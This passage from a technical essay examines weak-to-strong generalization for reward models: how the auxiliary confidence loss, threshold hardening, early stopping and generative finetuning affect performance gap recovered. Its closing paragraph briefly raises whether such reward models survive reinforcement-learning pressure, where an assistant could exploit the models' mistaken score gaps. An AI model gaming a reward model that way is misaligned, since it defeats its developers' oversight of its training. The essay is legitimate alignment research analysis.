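Suppose the student scores two replies at 0.5 and 1.5, which gives the second a probability of 0.73, and the weak label is 0.4. Naive finetuning has a gradient of 0.33 on the score difference, which pulls the scores together and would eventually reverse their order. With α = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5, the target is 0.7 and the gradient is 0.03, so the student's preference barely changes.

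The half-and-half threshold also fits if the order of the replies is random, because each class then has half of the comparisons on average. The rule is also more accurate here than on text, because Burns and colleagues trained their reward models in batches of 220. The number of comparisons in which people preferred the second reply differs from 110 by about 6 on average, so a student with a perfect ranking would get about 2.7% of its hardened targets wrong, compared with 7% in a batch of 32.

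If the data instead always listed the preferred reply second, the threshold would make half of the hardened targets wrong even for a perfect student. The student would put every probability above 0.5, but the threshold would still assign the lower half of the batch to the first reply. OpenAI does not describe the order of its replies, but shuffling them is easy. A program can also enter each comparison in both orders, so that the probabilities come in pairs p and 1 − p and the median is exactly 0.5.

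Reward models hardly need the threshold rule. The student scores each reply in a separate pass, without seeing the other reply or knowing which came first, and a constant added to all its scores cancels in the difference. It therefore cannot develop a general preference for second replies, the kind of drift that the threshold guards against on text. It can still learn to rely on an easy clue such as length. If it gives much higher scores to longer replies, it is confident about almost every pair, and the second term of the loss is close to zero whether or not people like long replies.

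The task format therefore cannot explain a failure, if there was one. Chess is different because the published threshold does not apply there.

### Why reward models may gain little

Naive finetuning on the reward data usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and PGR almost never exceeded 20%, even for small gaps. The plotted accuracies also lie close together, on an axis from 60% to 72%, so a PGR of 10% corresponds to about one percentage point of accuracy.

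The confidence loss probably has little to reinforce on reward modeling, because the student is barely more accurate than its supervisor. Suppose the supervisor is right on 62% of the comparisons, the ceiling is 71% and the student reaches 62.9%. If the student and supervisor disagree on 10% of the comparisons, the student is right in 54.5% of those cases. If they disagree on 20%, it is right in only 52%. Burns and colleagues found that larger students disagree with their supervisor more often on this task too, but since PGR does not rise with size as it does on text, much of the additional disagreement is probably close to a coin toss. The loss would then reinforce nearly as many of the student's mistakes as its corrections. This is an inference from the naive results, and nobody has published an experiment that tests it.

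Early stopping gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. At large gaps, students on this task do copy some errors late in training, but stopping each one at its best point typically improved PGR by only about 5 points, compared with 15 on text. Those 5 points are not an upper limit on what the loss could gain, because it can do more than hold a student near its peak. On text, the loss gained about 55 points at the widest gap, far more than perfect stopping did, so it must also have raised the peak.

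Burns and colleagues suggest a different possible reason for the poor results of naive finetuning: pretrained models may not naturally represent which of two replies a person would prefer, in which case the task is not "salient" to them. A model pretrained on internet text has seen many true and false statements about science, but few explicit judgments of a chat assistant's replies.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also tests generative finetuning as a way to improve the student's results on reward modeling. Before the student sees any weak labels, it trains as an ordinary language model on the conversations and replies in the reward data, including the badly rated replies but not the ratings. In a 2017 precedent, a model trained only to predict the text of online reviews came to represent whether a review was positive.

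Generative finetuning raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points. It also improves models trained on true labels, so Burns and colleagues gave the strong ceiling the same extra training, which makes the comparison stricter. For example, if the supervisor is at 62%, the student rises to 64.25% and the ceiling rises from 70% to 71%, PGR is 0.25 against the new ceiling and would have been 0.28 against the old one. PGR also improved when the supervisors had the extra training. Combined with perfect early stopping, PGR reached about 30% to 40%, which they consider competitive with their results on text and chess, though a developer without true labels could not know when to stop.

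The experiment shows that the procedure works, but the explanation by salience remains a conjecture. Some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the student may have learned things about good replies that a developer would not know in the situation the experiment imitates. Collecting replies only from weaker models would remove this doubt, but the team left that for later. Whether or not salience is the reason, a student with a higher PGR is right in more of its disagreements with the weak supervisor, so the confidence loss should have a better chance of helping after generative finetuning than before it. The OpenAI results do not include that combination.

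Preference data may also conflict with an assumption behind the loss. Rewarding confidence makes sense if nearly every example clearly belongs to one class, as Grandvalet and Bengio assumed for their entropy penalty. That fits science questions, whose answers are right or wrong, but people can split almost evenly over two decent replies. The best prediction is then close to 0.5, while a hardened target of 0 or 1 trains the student to be certain. Even the ceiling models in the OpenAI plots get more than a quarter of the comparisons wrong, and it is unknown how many of those errors come from divided opinion and how many from limited ability.

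Public preference data would allow a direct test, but existing comparisons do not always use the OpenAI settings. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* includes such data, but with small GPT-2 models and an α of only 0.2. Its result in favor of reverse cross-entropy is therefore little evidence about the strong self-training that α = 0.75 produces.

Accuracy on comparisons is also only a proxy for how well a reward model serves its purpose, which is to train an assistant through reinforcement learning to earn high scores. Burns and colleagues left out that step and list as an open question whether their reward models would withstand the pressure of that training. The confidence loss makes this question more important because it changes the size of the scores. When a student overrides a weak label of 0.2, the gap between its two scores is more than three times as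 large with α = 0.75 as with α = 0.5. Both students are equally accurate on that comparison, but an assistant trained on the wider gap has correspondingly more to gain from the student's choice, even when that choice is a mistake.
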